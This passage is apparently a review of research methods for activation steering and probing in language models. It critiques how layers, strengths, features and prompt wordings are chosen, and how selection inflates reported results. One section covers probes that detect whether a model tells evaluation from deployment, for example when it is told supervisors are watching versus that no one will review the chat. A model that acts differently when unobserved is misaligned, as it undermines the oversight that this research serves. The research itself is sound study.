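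Changing the search method altered the circuits more than changing the task did. For heads and MLP blocks, the Jaccard index between EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task averaged 0.23, while the index between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. Confirming a circuit on held-out prompts shows that it has an effect, but a researcher using another method might have confirmed a largely different circuit.

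### Features for steering

Sparse autoencoders offer researchers even more candidates. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) studied autoencoders with about 16,000 features per layer, each with a direction that can serve as a steering vector. Researchers usually find a feature for a concept by looking at the text that activates it. Arad and colleagues argue that this often selects features that detect the concept in the input but don't make the model write about it.

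They propose an "output score" for each feature. To compute it, they first find the words that the feature's direction most promotes when applied directly to the model's output. They then amplify the feature while the model processes a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and measure how likely one of those words becomes as the next word. This requires one run per feature and no labelled data.

They tested the score on AxBench, a benchmark on which Wu and colleagues (2025) had found that sparse autoencoders steer worse than simple alternatives. A language model gives each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent, and the benchmark combines them. The table gives results for two layers of Gemma-2-9B, with two of Wu and colleagues' other methods for comparison. LoRA is a light form of fine-tuning.

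| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Features, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Features, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement from filtering, but they are comparing their filtered features with Wu and colleagues' results. In Arad and colleagues' own experiments, the strictest filter raised the score over that of unfiltered features by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. Much of the improvement must therefore come from other differences between the two studies.

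The output score depends on a neutral prompt and the model's own weights, so a feature cannot pass the filter just because it happened to do well on AxBench's questions. However, AxBench pairs each concept with a feature, so discarding a feature appears to discard its concept. If so, the filtered averages cover only the concepts that the remaining features steer well, while the figures for LoRA and prompting cover all of them. The filtered averages would then be useful to someone who can choose among concepts, but not to someone who needs to steer towards a particular one.

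An earlier experiment in the same paper has a different weakness, which is that its measure of steering success uses the same words as the output score. The measure counts how often the steered text contains the words that the feature promotes. Filtering by output score roughly doubled this measure, while filtering at random had no effect. Some of the agreement between the score and the measure comes from the shared words, and testing on new prompts would not remove it.

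In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected features using labelled data. They matched features to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, removed features with low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches. They adjusted the pipeline by hand after looking at steering results for seven forums at layer 32, so those results partly reflect the tuning. They held out four other forums and all of layer 17, and results from these are better evidence that the pipeline works in general. Overall, they report performance close to LoRA's but below prompting. Since the pipeline keeps only the best matches, this finding again applies to concepts for which a good feature exists.

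Researchers can also tune the selection rule itself. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (2026) ranks features by how much amplifying them changes the model's next-token predictions, and reports 52.5% better steering across three models than when features are selected by output score. A comparison like this is fair only if the researchers chose the new rule without using the scores they report.

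Steering with several features at once again raises the problem of choosing a subset. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) kept the top half of a ranked list and replaced the other half with features drawn at random from those ranked nearby. Some of these mixed sets steered better than the original list, which the paper takes as evidence that ranking misses the best combinations. That may be true, but with enough random sets, a few will beat the original by luck even if all the sets are equally good. To tell which explanation is right, a researcher would have to pick the best mixed set first, then compare it with the original list on new prompts.

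## Choosing where and how strongly to steer

A steering sweep takes much more compute than a probing sweep because every configuration requires generating and grading new answers. The choices of layer and strength also depend on each other. A strength that works at one layer may do nothing at another or turn the output into nonsense, so researchers usually sweep the two together.

### The trade-off between effect and quality

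In a typical sweep, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026, *Sweep Less, Steer More*) steered three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters towards five behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination. They tried 22 layers and five strengths, which makes 110 configurations per behaviour. Most strengths in such a sweep are unusable. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026, *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*) found that weak steering has little effect and strong steering makes the text incoherent. Ranking configurations by the behaviour alone can favour incoherent text, because a judge may score it as hallucination.

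Researchers balance the steering effect against the quality of the output in different ways. The steering benchmark AxBench takes the harmonic mean of its ratings for concept, instruction and fluency, so an answer scores zero if any rating is zero (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025, *HYPERSTEER*). *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) uses two other benchmarks and reports the largest effect among strengths that kept fluency and adherence to the prompt above 85%.

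These rules can select different strengths. The table gives made-up average ratings for three strengths on AxBench's scale of 0 to 2. For simplicity, the harmonic mean is calculated from these averages.

| Strength | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.38 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.17 |

The harmonic mean is highest at a strength of 4. An 85% floor requires ratings of at least 1.7 for instruction and fluency, which leaves only a strength of 2, and ignoring quality would lead to a choice of 6. A researcher who sees these numbers before committing to a rule can pick whichever rule makes a favoured method look best. Fresh test data may not correct this, because the method may really be better under that rule. The researcher should therefore write down the rule before the sweep, including what to do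 if no configuration meets the floor.

The rule can also cover general ability, which a fluency rating does not measure. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) tested the steered models in *TOPOSTEER* on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and found only small changes in accuracy. A researcher could set a limit in advance on how far accuracy may fall.

A configuration can pass a quality floor by luck. For open-ended answers, Hundia and colleagues accepted a configuration only if more than 28 of 32 validation answers were at least partly fluent. A configuration that gives such answers 90% of the time would pass about 60% of the time. In a large sweep, some configurations will pass by luck, so it is worth measuring the winner's fluency again on the test set. The exact cut-off probably mattered little in this study, since for most configurations either almost none or a large majority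 of the answers were broken.

### What selection added in one large sweep

In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) measured how well their main result held up when they chose the settings on separate questions. The paper examines which text to use when building a steering vector. It compares a common method, which averages activations over answers that already show the behaviour, with reading the activation at the last token of a prompt, just before the model produces the behaviour. The tests covered three models and 20 targets, such as mentioning cats, sounding angry or refusing to answer.

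For each kind of source text, they tried four layers to read from, four layers to steer and a range of strengths, and kept the highest success rate. They counted an answer as a success if it showed the behaviour and remained readable. For the main results, they chose the settings on the same questions they used to calculate the reported scores.

They then repeated the central comparisons over five random splits. In each split, they chose both layers and the strength on validation questions and scored that choice on the other questions. The table shows gains over averaging finished answers, in percentage points. The "request" source contains a question and an instruction to show the behaviour. The "request and examples" source adds three worked examples and an answer that stops just before the behaviour would appear.

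| Model | Source text | Main gain | Held-out gain (interval) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Request | 21.7 | 19.8 (14.7 to 24.9) | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Request and examples | 27.0 | 25.3 (19.2 to 31.5) | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Request | 31.3 | 28.7 (21.9 to 35.4) | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Request and examples | 44.7 | 41.4 (32.5 to 49.2) | 3.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Request | 30.5 | 28.1 (20.8 to 34.8) | 2.4 |
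| Gemma-2-9B | Request and examples | 34.4 | 32.0 (25.1 to 38.8) | 2.4 |

Choosing on the test questions added between 1.7 and 3.3 points, or 6% to 9% of each gain, which is far too little to change the conclusion. The difference also includes some regret, because the held-out version had fewer questions to choose with.

The success rates may be inflated by more than the gain over the baseline. The baseline's best configuration was also chosen on the test questions, so subtracting its score cancels much of the inflation. Suppose 16 pairs of layers were equally good and had independent errors. With 100 questions and a true success rate of 50%, the best pair would look 8.8 points better than it was, on average. At 20%, about the baseline's average, it would look 7.1 points better, so the gain would be inflated by only 1.7 points. The layers surely differ in quality, so the real inflation is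 probably smaller, but the example shows how a comparison can be sound even when both scores are inflated. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their absolute numbers may overstate what one preselected setting would achieve.

The held-out check did not cover tail subtraction, which Ye and colleagues introduced in the same paper. Tail subtraction removes the part of the activation that comes from the final question and the start of the answer. They report gains of 9 to 26 points over the next-best way of building the vector, so inflation of a few points would not overturn the result.

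### Locking the strength on a tuning half

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria et al., 2026) reduced the number of choices by fixing the layer in advance and tuning only the strength. The study tested whether ready-made vectors for the roles of Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge reduce sycophancy as well as a vector built for the purpose. It used 300 questions in which a user states a philosophical opinion and the model chooses between two answers, one of which agrees with the user.

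They divided the questions into tuning and test halves, keeping the two answer orders of each question together. They tried eight non-zero strengths, four in each direction, repeated the tuning with five random seeds, and kept the strength that was selected most often. On the test questions, the three role vectors reduced the model's preference for the agreeing answer 68% as much as the purpose-built vector did on Gemma 2 27B, and 98% as much on Qwen 3 32B.

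The tuning and test questions were not completely separate. They never overlapped within a seed, but the locked strength was chosen using several seeds. In each of the three test runs, 18 to 22 of the 150 test questions (12% to 15%) had also appeared in another seed's tuning set. Kelkar and colleagues disclose this overlap but did not measure its effect, which is probably small because at most about 15% of any overestimate from tuning could carry over to the test average. Splitting the questions once before any tuning, and using that split for every seed, would have avoided the problem.

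Their rule for choosing the strength picked the one whose effect, in the expected direction, differed most from that of random vectors, and it ignored text quality. On Qwen, it chose the maximum strength of 500 for the Pacifist role, at which the model repeated "the truth that is the truth". It also chose negative strengths, which steer away from the role, for Peacekeeper and Collaborator, two other roles expected to increase sycophancy. The Qwen results for those two roles therefore could not show whether steering towards them increases sycophancy.

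Using a separate tuning half also does not remove the selection bias from choosing which vectors to feature. The three role vectors came from a larger experiment with 24 conditions by Kelkar and colleagues. Steering towards two other critical roles, Scientist and Contrarian, reduced sycophancy on Gemma, but on Qwen only steering away from them did. The 68% and 98% figures therefore apply only to the three featured vectors, and another critical role might behave differently.

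Qwen also judged all 16 true-or-false claims correctly in a test of factual accuracy when steered with the Skeptic or Judge vector. This result is reassuring but imprecise, because a model that was wrong 17% of the time would still get all 16 right about once in 20 tries.

### Choosing layers separately for each input

Selection on test data is most extreme when a researcher picks a different configuration for each test input. Suppose that steering at each of 32 layers changes the probability of the right answer by a random amount, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points, and that nobody can predict which layer will help on which input. No layer is worth using, but a researcher who uses the right answer to pick the best layer for each input will report an average gain of about 21 points. A larger test set does not reduce this figure, because the researcher picks the best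 layer again for every new input.

In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) measured how much of such a gain a usable method can recover. They steered two models towards six traits, such as conscientiousness, and tested them on yes-or-no questions with a known trait-consistent answer. For each test input, they tried all 4,960 sets of three layers and kept the set that most increased the probability of that answer. This gives an upper limit that a deployed system could not reach in the same way, because the search requires knowing the answer.

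They compared it with several ways of choosing layers, including their own method, W2S-Multi, which predicts a ranking of layers from the prompt text. The table averages their results over the six traits and includes only inputs where the unsteered model gave the intended answer a probability below 99%.

| How the three layers were chosen | Needs test answers | Gain on Llama-3-8B, in points | Gain on Aya-Expanse-8B, in points |
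|---|---|---|---|
| Best set for each input | Yes | 32.5 | 21.7 |
| Best single set on the test inputs | Yes | 26.0 | 16.6 |
| Best single set on training inputs | No | 25.4 | 15.9 |
| W2S-Multi | No | 30.3 | 15.3 |
| Two sets, one for each predicted answer | No | 30.1 | 20.8 |

W2S-Multi falls 2.2 points short of the upper limit on Llama and 6.4 points short on Aya. Nelwan and Wicaksono report that it recovers an average of 93% of the limit across traits on Llama (95% interval 90% to 96%) and 66% on Aya (51% to 78%). The Aya figure is less certain because there were only 8 to 32 such inputs per trait.

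The number of separate choices matters more here than the number of candidates. Choosing one of 4,960 sets on the test inputs instead of on training inputs adds less than a point on either model. Choosing a new set for every input adds another five or six points.

Much of that extra gain comes from knowing the answer. If the intended answer is "yes", the search can pick layers that push the model towards "yes" on any question. The method in the last row of the table imitates this without test labels. It uses a classifier to predict whether the intended answer is yes or no, then applies one of two fixed sets of layers chosen on training inputs. This recovers over 90% of the upper limit on both models, so ranking layers separately for each input adds little on Llama and does worse on Aya. But finding the two sets took 155 times as many steered runs as training W2S-Multi. With equal budgets,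 the two-set method did better in all 12 comparisons on Aya but worse in eight of 12 on Llama.

Nelwan and Wicaksono also report that in all 12 comparisons, an input's own best layers beat the best layers of another input with the same answer. They take this as evidence that different inputs need different layers. But each input's best set was chosen by testing all 4,960 sets on that same input, so no set taken from another input could beat it. Only the size of the difference is informative, and a fair test would need a second measurement, such as one on a reworded version of the same question.

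### Shrinking the search

One way to reduce both compute and selection inflation is to choose the layer from the activations used to build the steering vector, before steering at all. Hundia and colleagues did this with a measure of how well a layer separates examples of the behaviour from counterexamples. They projected every training activation onto the line joining the two class means and calculated

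d′ = |m₁ − m₂| / √((s₁² + s₂²)/2)

where m₁ and m₂ are the means of the projected values for the two classes, and s₁² and s₂² are their variances. They then steered only at the layer with the highest d′, trying five strengths, or at the top three layers. The table shows the median share of the full sweep's improvement that each shortcut recovered, over 15 combinations of model and behaviour (only those where steering helped, in the multiple-choice test).

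| Test, and source of the steering vector | Top layer, 5 runs | Top three layers, 15 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Open-ended, average over the answer | 89% | 100% |
| Open-ended, last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Open-ended, last token of the answer | 33% | 90% |

In one setting, five steered runs recovered a median of 89% of what 110 runs achieved. Some results were far below the medians. For example, with vectors from the last token of the prompt, steering Llama-3.1-8B towards hallucination scored 0.44 at the top-ranked layer and 0.97 at the best one.

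Hundia and colleagues describe choosing layers and strengths on validation data, but test scores may have influenced the choice. The full sweep and the top-three shortlist have different test scores in 34 of the 60 comparisons, and the full sweep scores higher in all 34, sometimes by only 0.01. With 32 or 50 test examples, the full sweep should occasionally score lower by chance if the choice was made on validation data. If test scores did influence the choice, they inflated the full sweep's results more than the shortlist's, and the shortlist may be slightly better than the table suggests.

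The smaller search also reduces selection inflation. If the configurations are equally good and independent, the best score exceeds true performance by an average of 2.54 standard errors when chosen from 110 configurations, and by 1.16 when chosen from five.

TopoSteer, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, chooses layers without any steered runs. It puts all coordinates on a common scale, then, for each pair of examples, subtracts the activation without the behaviour from the activation with it. It connects these differences with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of straight lines that joins them all, and picks the layers where the tree's total length is greatest. A variant first scales every difference to the same length, so that only direction matters.

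The reasoning behind TopoSteer is almost the opposite of that behind d′. If the class means stay fixed and the examples become more varied, d′ falls and the network grows longer, so the two rules can rank the same layers in reverse order. The table averages Nguyen and colleagues' results over five models and over sets of one, two or three layers, with all layers in a set steered at once. The score is the average probability of the intended answer across six traits.

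| Layers chosen by | Average probability of the intended answer |
|---|---|
| No steering | 75.3% |
| Random choice | 77.5% |
| Separation of the two classes | 77.1% |
| LayerNavigator | 78.8% |
| TopoSteer | 78.9% |
| TopoSteer, equal-length variant | 81.5% |

LayerNavigator, an earlier method, combines separation with how consistently the differences point in one direction. Separation alone did no better than random choice, which conflicts with Hundia and colleagues' results for d′. This could be because Nguyen and colleagues used a fixed strength of 1, while Hundia and colleagues tuned the strength at each layer and excluded the first ten layers from the start.

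Nguyen and colleagues report that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons, with one tie. That count matches the equal-length variant, while the default version won seven and lost seven. They highlight a gain from the default on Llama-8B and gains from the variant on Qwen-3B. TopoSteer chose layers without using steering scores, but picking the better version after seeing the results is still a form of selection. Most of the variant's advantage also comes from Qwen-3B, without which its average lead over LayerNavigator falls from 2.7 points to 0.5.

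Geometric rules can also be sensitive to the wording of the examples. Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, altered the prompts used to build steering vectors, for example with synonyms and misspellings, and reran LayerNavigator. They report that the selected layer moved by up to 17 positions, but their detailed results include average shifts of 20 for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

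These are extreme cases. The median shift was about three layers across the 36 combinations of model, trait and vector type in Le and Le's main results. Every shift above ten layers involved vectors from principal component analysis, which follow the main direction of variation in the activations. The largest average shift for difference-of-means vectors was 6.7 layers. Le and Le also chose the alterations to make steering fail, so ordinary rewording would probably do less damage. A shift does little harm when neighbouring layers steer equally well, but it is easy to rerun such a rule on reworded examples and check whether it selects the same layer.

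### Equal tuning budgets

Testing on held-out questions removes the luck from a method's score, but the method still has an advantage if its developers tuned it more thoroughly than the methods it is compared with.

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the ranking of methods depends on the tuning. It tests two methods that condense worked examples into a vector, so that the model can do a task without seeing the examples. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads. A task vector is an activation recorded from a prompt that contains examples, and it replaces the model's activation at one layer. The tests covered up to 36 models and 11 tasks, such as giving antonyms and translating words. The table shows how often each method reached a given share of the model's accuracy with five examples in the prompt.

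| Method | Settings searched | At least 50% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | Layer, two numbers of heads | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, full search | Layer, eight numbers of heads, eight strengths | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | Layer | 69% | 35% | 16% |

Function vectors do worse than task vectors with default settings but better after the full search. The comparison isn't exact, because the task-vector tests omitted two model families. For a model with 32 layers, the full search covers 2,048 configurations, while the task-vector search covers 32.

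Da Silva and colleagues also picked the highest scores on the test sets, which had only 50 word pairs for function vectors, so some of the rise from 20% to 52% is probably luck. This makes the apparent superiority of function vectors doubtful, but it doesn't undermine the main conclusion that steering is unreliable, because even at 52%, almost half of the cases fall below the 90% mark.

Using the same strength for every method is less fair than tuning each one equally, because methods produce vectors of different lengths and models are more sensitive to some directions than to others. McKenzie and colleagues used sparse-autoencoder features to steer Llama-3.3-70B off topic and counted how often it interrupted itself and started again. This happened in 7.4% of answers when they calibrated the strength for each feature. When they applied one strength to all features, the rate peaked at 2.7%,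 because that strength was too weak for some features and produced gibberish with others. Tuning the strength for one method and imposing it on the rest puts the other methods at the same disadvantage.

Using a shared strength can reverse the sign of a result. In Nelwan and Wicaksono's experiments on Llama, steering four fixed layers at full strength lowered the probability of the intended answer by 4.0 points and raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to another model, by 143. At half strength, steering four layers chosen by the same rule raised the probability by 10.1 points and perplexity by 3.2.

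Tuning each concept separately avoids this problem but leaves little data for each choice. AxBench has ten evaluation prompts per concept. If scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.6, the highest-scoring of five equally good strengths will look about 0.22 too good on ten prompts. Averaging over 500 concepts makes the overall score more precise but doesn't reduce this inflation, because selection tends to inflate every concept's score. Choosing the strength on five prompts and scoring it on the other five removes the inflation.

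Xenos and colleagues tested every steering method on the same grid of strengths and tuned each concept separately by cross-validation. Their own method, CCS, takes the steering vector and removes the directions along which other concepts vary more than the target does. It beat every other steering method in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, but that result depends on tuning two further settings in CCS. With both fixed at default values, its lead over the best rival on AxBench fell from 0.31 to 0.17 for Gemma-2-9B, and on a personality benchmark it scored below the best rival on two of the three models. The final settings came from a majority vote across folds, so if Xenos and colleagues scored them on the same prompts, each prompt helped choose the settings it was used to test. CCS would then have benefited most, because it had more settings to tune than a plain difference of means.

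Researchers often don't tune prompts. Xenos and colleagues used one short instruction to focus on the concept, and it still beat CCS on AxBench, by 0.97 to 0.78 on Llama-3.1-8B and 1.03 to 0.84 on Gemma-2-9B. Those wins are convincing because prompting had less tuning than CCS. Its losses are weaker evidence. On an emotion benchmark with Gemma, prompting scored 76.7 and CCS 89.4, but a better instruction might have closed some of the gap. To test this, a researcher could try as many instructions as steering configurations, choose the best of each on the same selection questions using the same quality rule, and compare the two winners on the test set.

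## Choosing the prompts that define and test a direction

Researchers build a direction from contrasting prompts, then test it with more prompts, a format for the answers and often an instruction for a judge. Other wordings would have served as well, but papers usually report one number for one wording. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), for example, builds its direction from a single set of 16 prompt pairs. Splitting questions into fitting, selection and test sets does not show how much a result depends on the wording if all three sets use the same wording.

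### Thirty-six framings of the same tasks

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured this dependence for probes of evaluation awareness, which test whether a model's activations distinguish evaluation from deployment. Two earlier studies had used such probes to compare awareness across model sizes, with conflicting results. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported that awareness rises with size across 15 models. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found that the best layer's AUROC fell with size in Gemma 2, from 0.756 to 0.586, and had no steady trend in Qwen2.5.

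Noël wrote six introductions that describe an evaluation and six that describe deployment. One evaluation framing tells the model that human supervisors are watching the session. One deployment framing places it in a private chat that nobody will review. Crossing the two groups around identical task text gave 36 pairs of framings. For each pair, Noël built a difference-of-means direction and used it to separate 400 other prompts, labelled as testing or deployment. The score was

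score = highest value of |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer

The absolute value is there because a direction that ranks every case backwards separates the two classes as well as one that ranks them correctly. The table shows the scores of four Qwen2.5 models. All three rows use the evaluation framing with the supervisors, and only the deployment framing changes.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of model size |
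|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Service answering an app's requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

The first framing would lead a researcher to conclude that awareness rises with size, and the third that it falls. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive values and 15 negative.

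With only four models, this range is weak evidence by itself. If the scores were noise, each correlation would be equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, and 36 independent correlations would typically span about −0.95 to +0.95. Comparing separate halves of the 400 test prompts gives better evidence. The slopes of the 36 trends on one half correlated at 0.776 with the slopes on the other, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.874 for the full set. The trend for each pair of framings is therefore mostly a stable effect of the pair's wording, not of chance in the test prompts.

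The directions also differed depending on the pair of framings used to build them. Directions built from different pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.37, which is an angle of about 68 degrees. Two directions built from the same pair on different tasks had a similarity of 0.9995.

### Why more test items do not help

Noël used generalizability theory, a branch of statistics for measurements that depend on how someone takes them, to find out where the differences in scores came from. It divides the total variance into components, one for each source. The model component measures how much the models differ after averaging over framings and test items. The framing component measures how much some framings raise or lower every model's score together, which doesn't affect comparisons between models. The interaction between framing and model measures how much framings change the differences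 between models. In the table above, the 7B model comes first with one framing, last with another and second with the third, so the interaction is large.

The model component was 0.8% of the variance. For a comparison based on k pairs of framings and n blocks of test items, the reliability is

reliability = M / (M + F/k + T/n + R/(kn))

M is the variance between models, F is the variance from the interaction between framing and model, T is the variance from the interaction between test items and model, and R is the remaining variance. A value of 1 would mean that other framings and test items would give the same differences between models, and researchers conventionally aim for at least 0.80. Noël's published figures imply that F, T and R are roughly 46, 3.4 and 5 times as large as M. The table applies the formula to these values. Noël's design had four blocks of items.

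| Pairs of framings, k | Blocks of test items, n | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.020 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.021 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.43 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 0.54 |

Adding test items reduces only the last two terms and leaves the largest, F/k, unchanged. Adding framings reduces F/k, but it cannot bring the reliability to 0.80 here because the four models' scores barely differ once they are averaged over framings. Those averages span 0.023, while the published scores for the same models span 0.102.

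Noël estimates that about nine pairs of framings would be enough if models really differed as much as their published scores do. That assumption is generous, because each score comes from a single set of prompts and the spread across scores includes the effect of the prompts' wording. A calculation that treats the two sides of the contrast separately requires 56 evaluation framings. This separation is needed because 36 pairs built from 12 framings are not 36 independent samples. Treating the pairs as independent more than doubled the estimated reliability of the full design.

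### What survives of the earlier claims

Noël also reanalysed the two earlier studies using their released data. Their scores take the highest value over all layers, so even a useless direction scores above zero. With 200 test prompts in each class, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.029, and the best of ten independent layers would on average score about 0.054. Noël estimated that this effect made up a median of 30% of the values Chaudhary and colleagues reported. The effect was nearly as large for small models as for large ones, so removing it lowered the correlation between score and size only from +0.600 to +0.561. The corrected results still support the claim that awareness rises with size, but Noël did not have the prompts and computing power to apply a stricter correction.

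Noël applied the stricter check to four of Manek's Qwen2.5 scores by comparing them with the scores of control directions. Noël built the controls from the same prompts with the same procedure, but randomly reversed the sign of the difference within each pair before averaging, which removes any consistent information about evaluation. On average, the controls reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. Manek's released code contains two ways of formatting the prompts. One model beat its controls by more than two standard deviations with the first format, and two other models did with the second.

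Uninformative directions can score this well because the test prompts are easy to tell apart. Prompts labelled as testing are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while those labelled as deployment are real user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, so a direction can score well just by responding to format.

Manek's main claim concerned the depth of the best layer, which in Qwen2.5 was 97% of the way through the 3B model but only 3% of the way through the 32B model. When Noël resampled the items, the best layer moved across a median of 26% of the model's depth, and up to 83%, because several layers had almost the same score. A typical movement of 26% is too small to explain a shift from 97% to 3%, so the claim may still be true. But single best layers this unstable are weak evidence for it, and the distribution of best layers across resamples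 would be more informative.

Differences in the models and the code are more likely than the wording of the prompts to explain why the two studies disagree. Noël attributes the disagreement to wording, but both studies appear to have built their directions from the same 203 pairs of prompts. The crossed experiment shows only that a change of wording could reverse the trend. Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen out of their main analysis and found that changing the chat template considerably altered the peak score of one model. Noël wrote 12 versions of the scoring code that all fitted the published descriptions but differed in details such as which tokens they averaged over. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source.

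Noël's main estimates rest on four models from one family, none larger than 7 billion parameters. If those four happen to be equally aware, the model component would be small for any measure. Repeating the experiment on six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models again produced trends in both directions. The model component was larger, at 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2, and the reliability of a single pair of framings was 0.067 and 0.263, respectively. One framing is therefore not enough for any of the three families, but the 0.8% figure does not generalize to the other two.

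The framings are also deliberately varied, and the prompts researchers normally write might differ less. Noël replies that both published correlations fall inside the range of the 36 correlations, but that range covers nearly every possible correlation, so almost any published result would fall inside it.

### Crossing framing with format

A varied set of framings can also stop a probe from learning the wrong feature, such as prompt format. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a standard probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate benchmark questions from casual user requests, so context (evaluation or deployment) and format always changed together in the training data. When Devbunova rewrote user requests in benchmark format, the probe classed 94.5% of them as evaluation. It also classed every casually worded evaluation prompt as deployment.

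The second probe was trained on all four combinations of context and format. It misclassified 7.2% of the rewritten requests and none of the casual evaluation prompts. This is a large improvement, but the test prompts came from the same four sources as the training prompts, so the probe may have learned to recognise the sources. Prompts in a format absent from training would be a harder test.

### Wording matters less for some purposes

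Different prompts can produce different vectors that work about equally well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) built steering vectors from seven types of prompt, with and without instructions and worked examples. The cosine similarity between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Every type still shifted behaviour in the intended direction on average, and no type was consistently best. Larger changes to the source text can still matter, as when Ye and colleagues replaced finished answers with requests for the behaviour.

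In some designs, the questions matter more than the framings. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, combined five pairs of contrasting prompts with 100 questions for each of 20 concepts. They concluded that steering is harmed more when the direction changes from question to question than when prompt pairs give different directions for the same question. In Noël's experiment, however, a single task recovered a framing's direction almost exactly (cosine similarity 0.9925). When Noël repeated the test with Manek's prompts, which vary in form from item to item, one item gave a similarity of only 0.138. To find out which case applies, a researcher can build directions from separate halves of the questions and separate halves of the framings, then compare them.

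### Relabelling the answers

A steering vector's apparent effect can depend on the format of the test. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used NormBank, a dataset in which a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected depending on the situation. They built vectors from prompts where A meant taboo, B meant normal and C meant expected. A vector meant to push the model from "taboo" to "expected" would then raise the probability of C. That could be because the vector represents the idea of "expected", or because it simply makes the letter C more likely.

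To separate these explanations, they kept the vector, layer and strength fixed and asked the same held-out questions with the letters reassigned. If A now means "expected", a vector that encodes the meaning should favour A, and one that encodes the letter should still favour C. The table gives average results for four models and three pairs of labels. Each figure is the change in the log-likelihood of the target answer relative to the answer the vector pushes away from, minus the change that random vectors caused.

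| Meaning of A, B and C in the test | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (as when building) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The first row is the usual test, which uses fresh questions with the original labels, and it cannot distinguish the two explanations. In the other rows, the vectors still steered the model toward the old letters, but their effect on the intended meaning shrank and sometimes reversed.

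That experiment did not separate a letter from its position on the page, so Gao and colleagues crossed the six assignments of meanings with three sets of symbols (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3) and six orders of the rows, making 108 conditions. In all four models, the vectors favoured symbols by their place in the set more than by their row. A vector that had favoured C also tended to favour Z and 3, though less strongly. This effect was larger than the effect on meaning in every model except Qwen2.5-7B, where it was smaller.

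Vectors built with Inference-Time Intervention also favoured the old letters on NormBank, in the three models where the method worked. The effect depends on the task as well. On a dataset of actions labelled bad, ok or good, ordinary steering vectors followed the meaning more than the letters on average. Multiple-choice gains therefore do not always come from favouring particular letters, but a researcher has to relabel the answers to find out whether they do.

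Relabelling can also improve the vector. Gao and colleagues built a vector under each of the six assignments and averaged them, which made the result less dependent on letters in every model. Averaging reduced the vector's effect in the original format from 4.62 to 1.26, but raised it from 2.85 to 3.91 when the model had to answer with the label words themselves. Choosing a vector by its score in the original format would therefore have favoured the one that relied more on letters. The 108-condition test of the averaged vector used the same six assignments that were used to build it, so it does not show how well the vector would work under a new assignment.

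### Open answers and the judge's instructions

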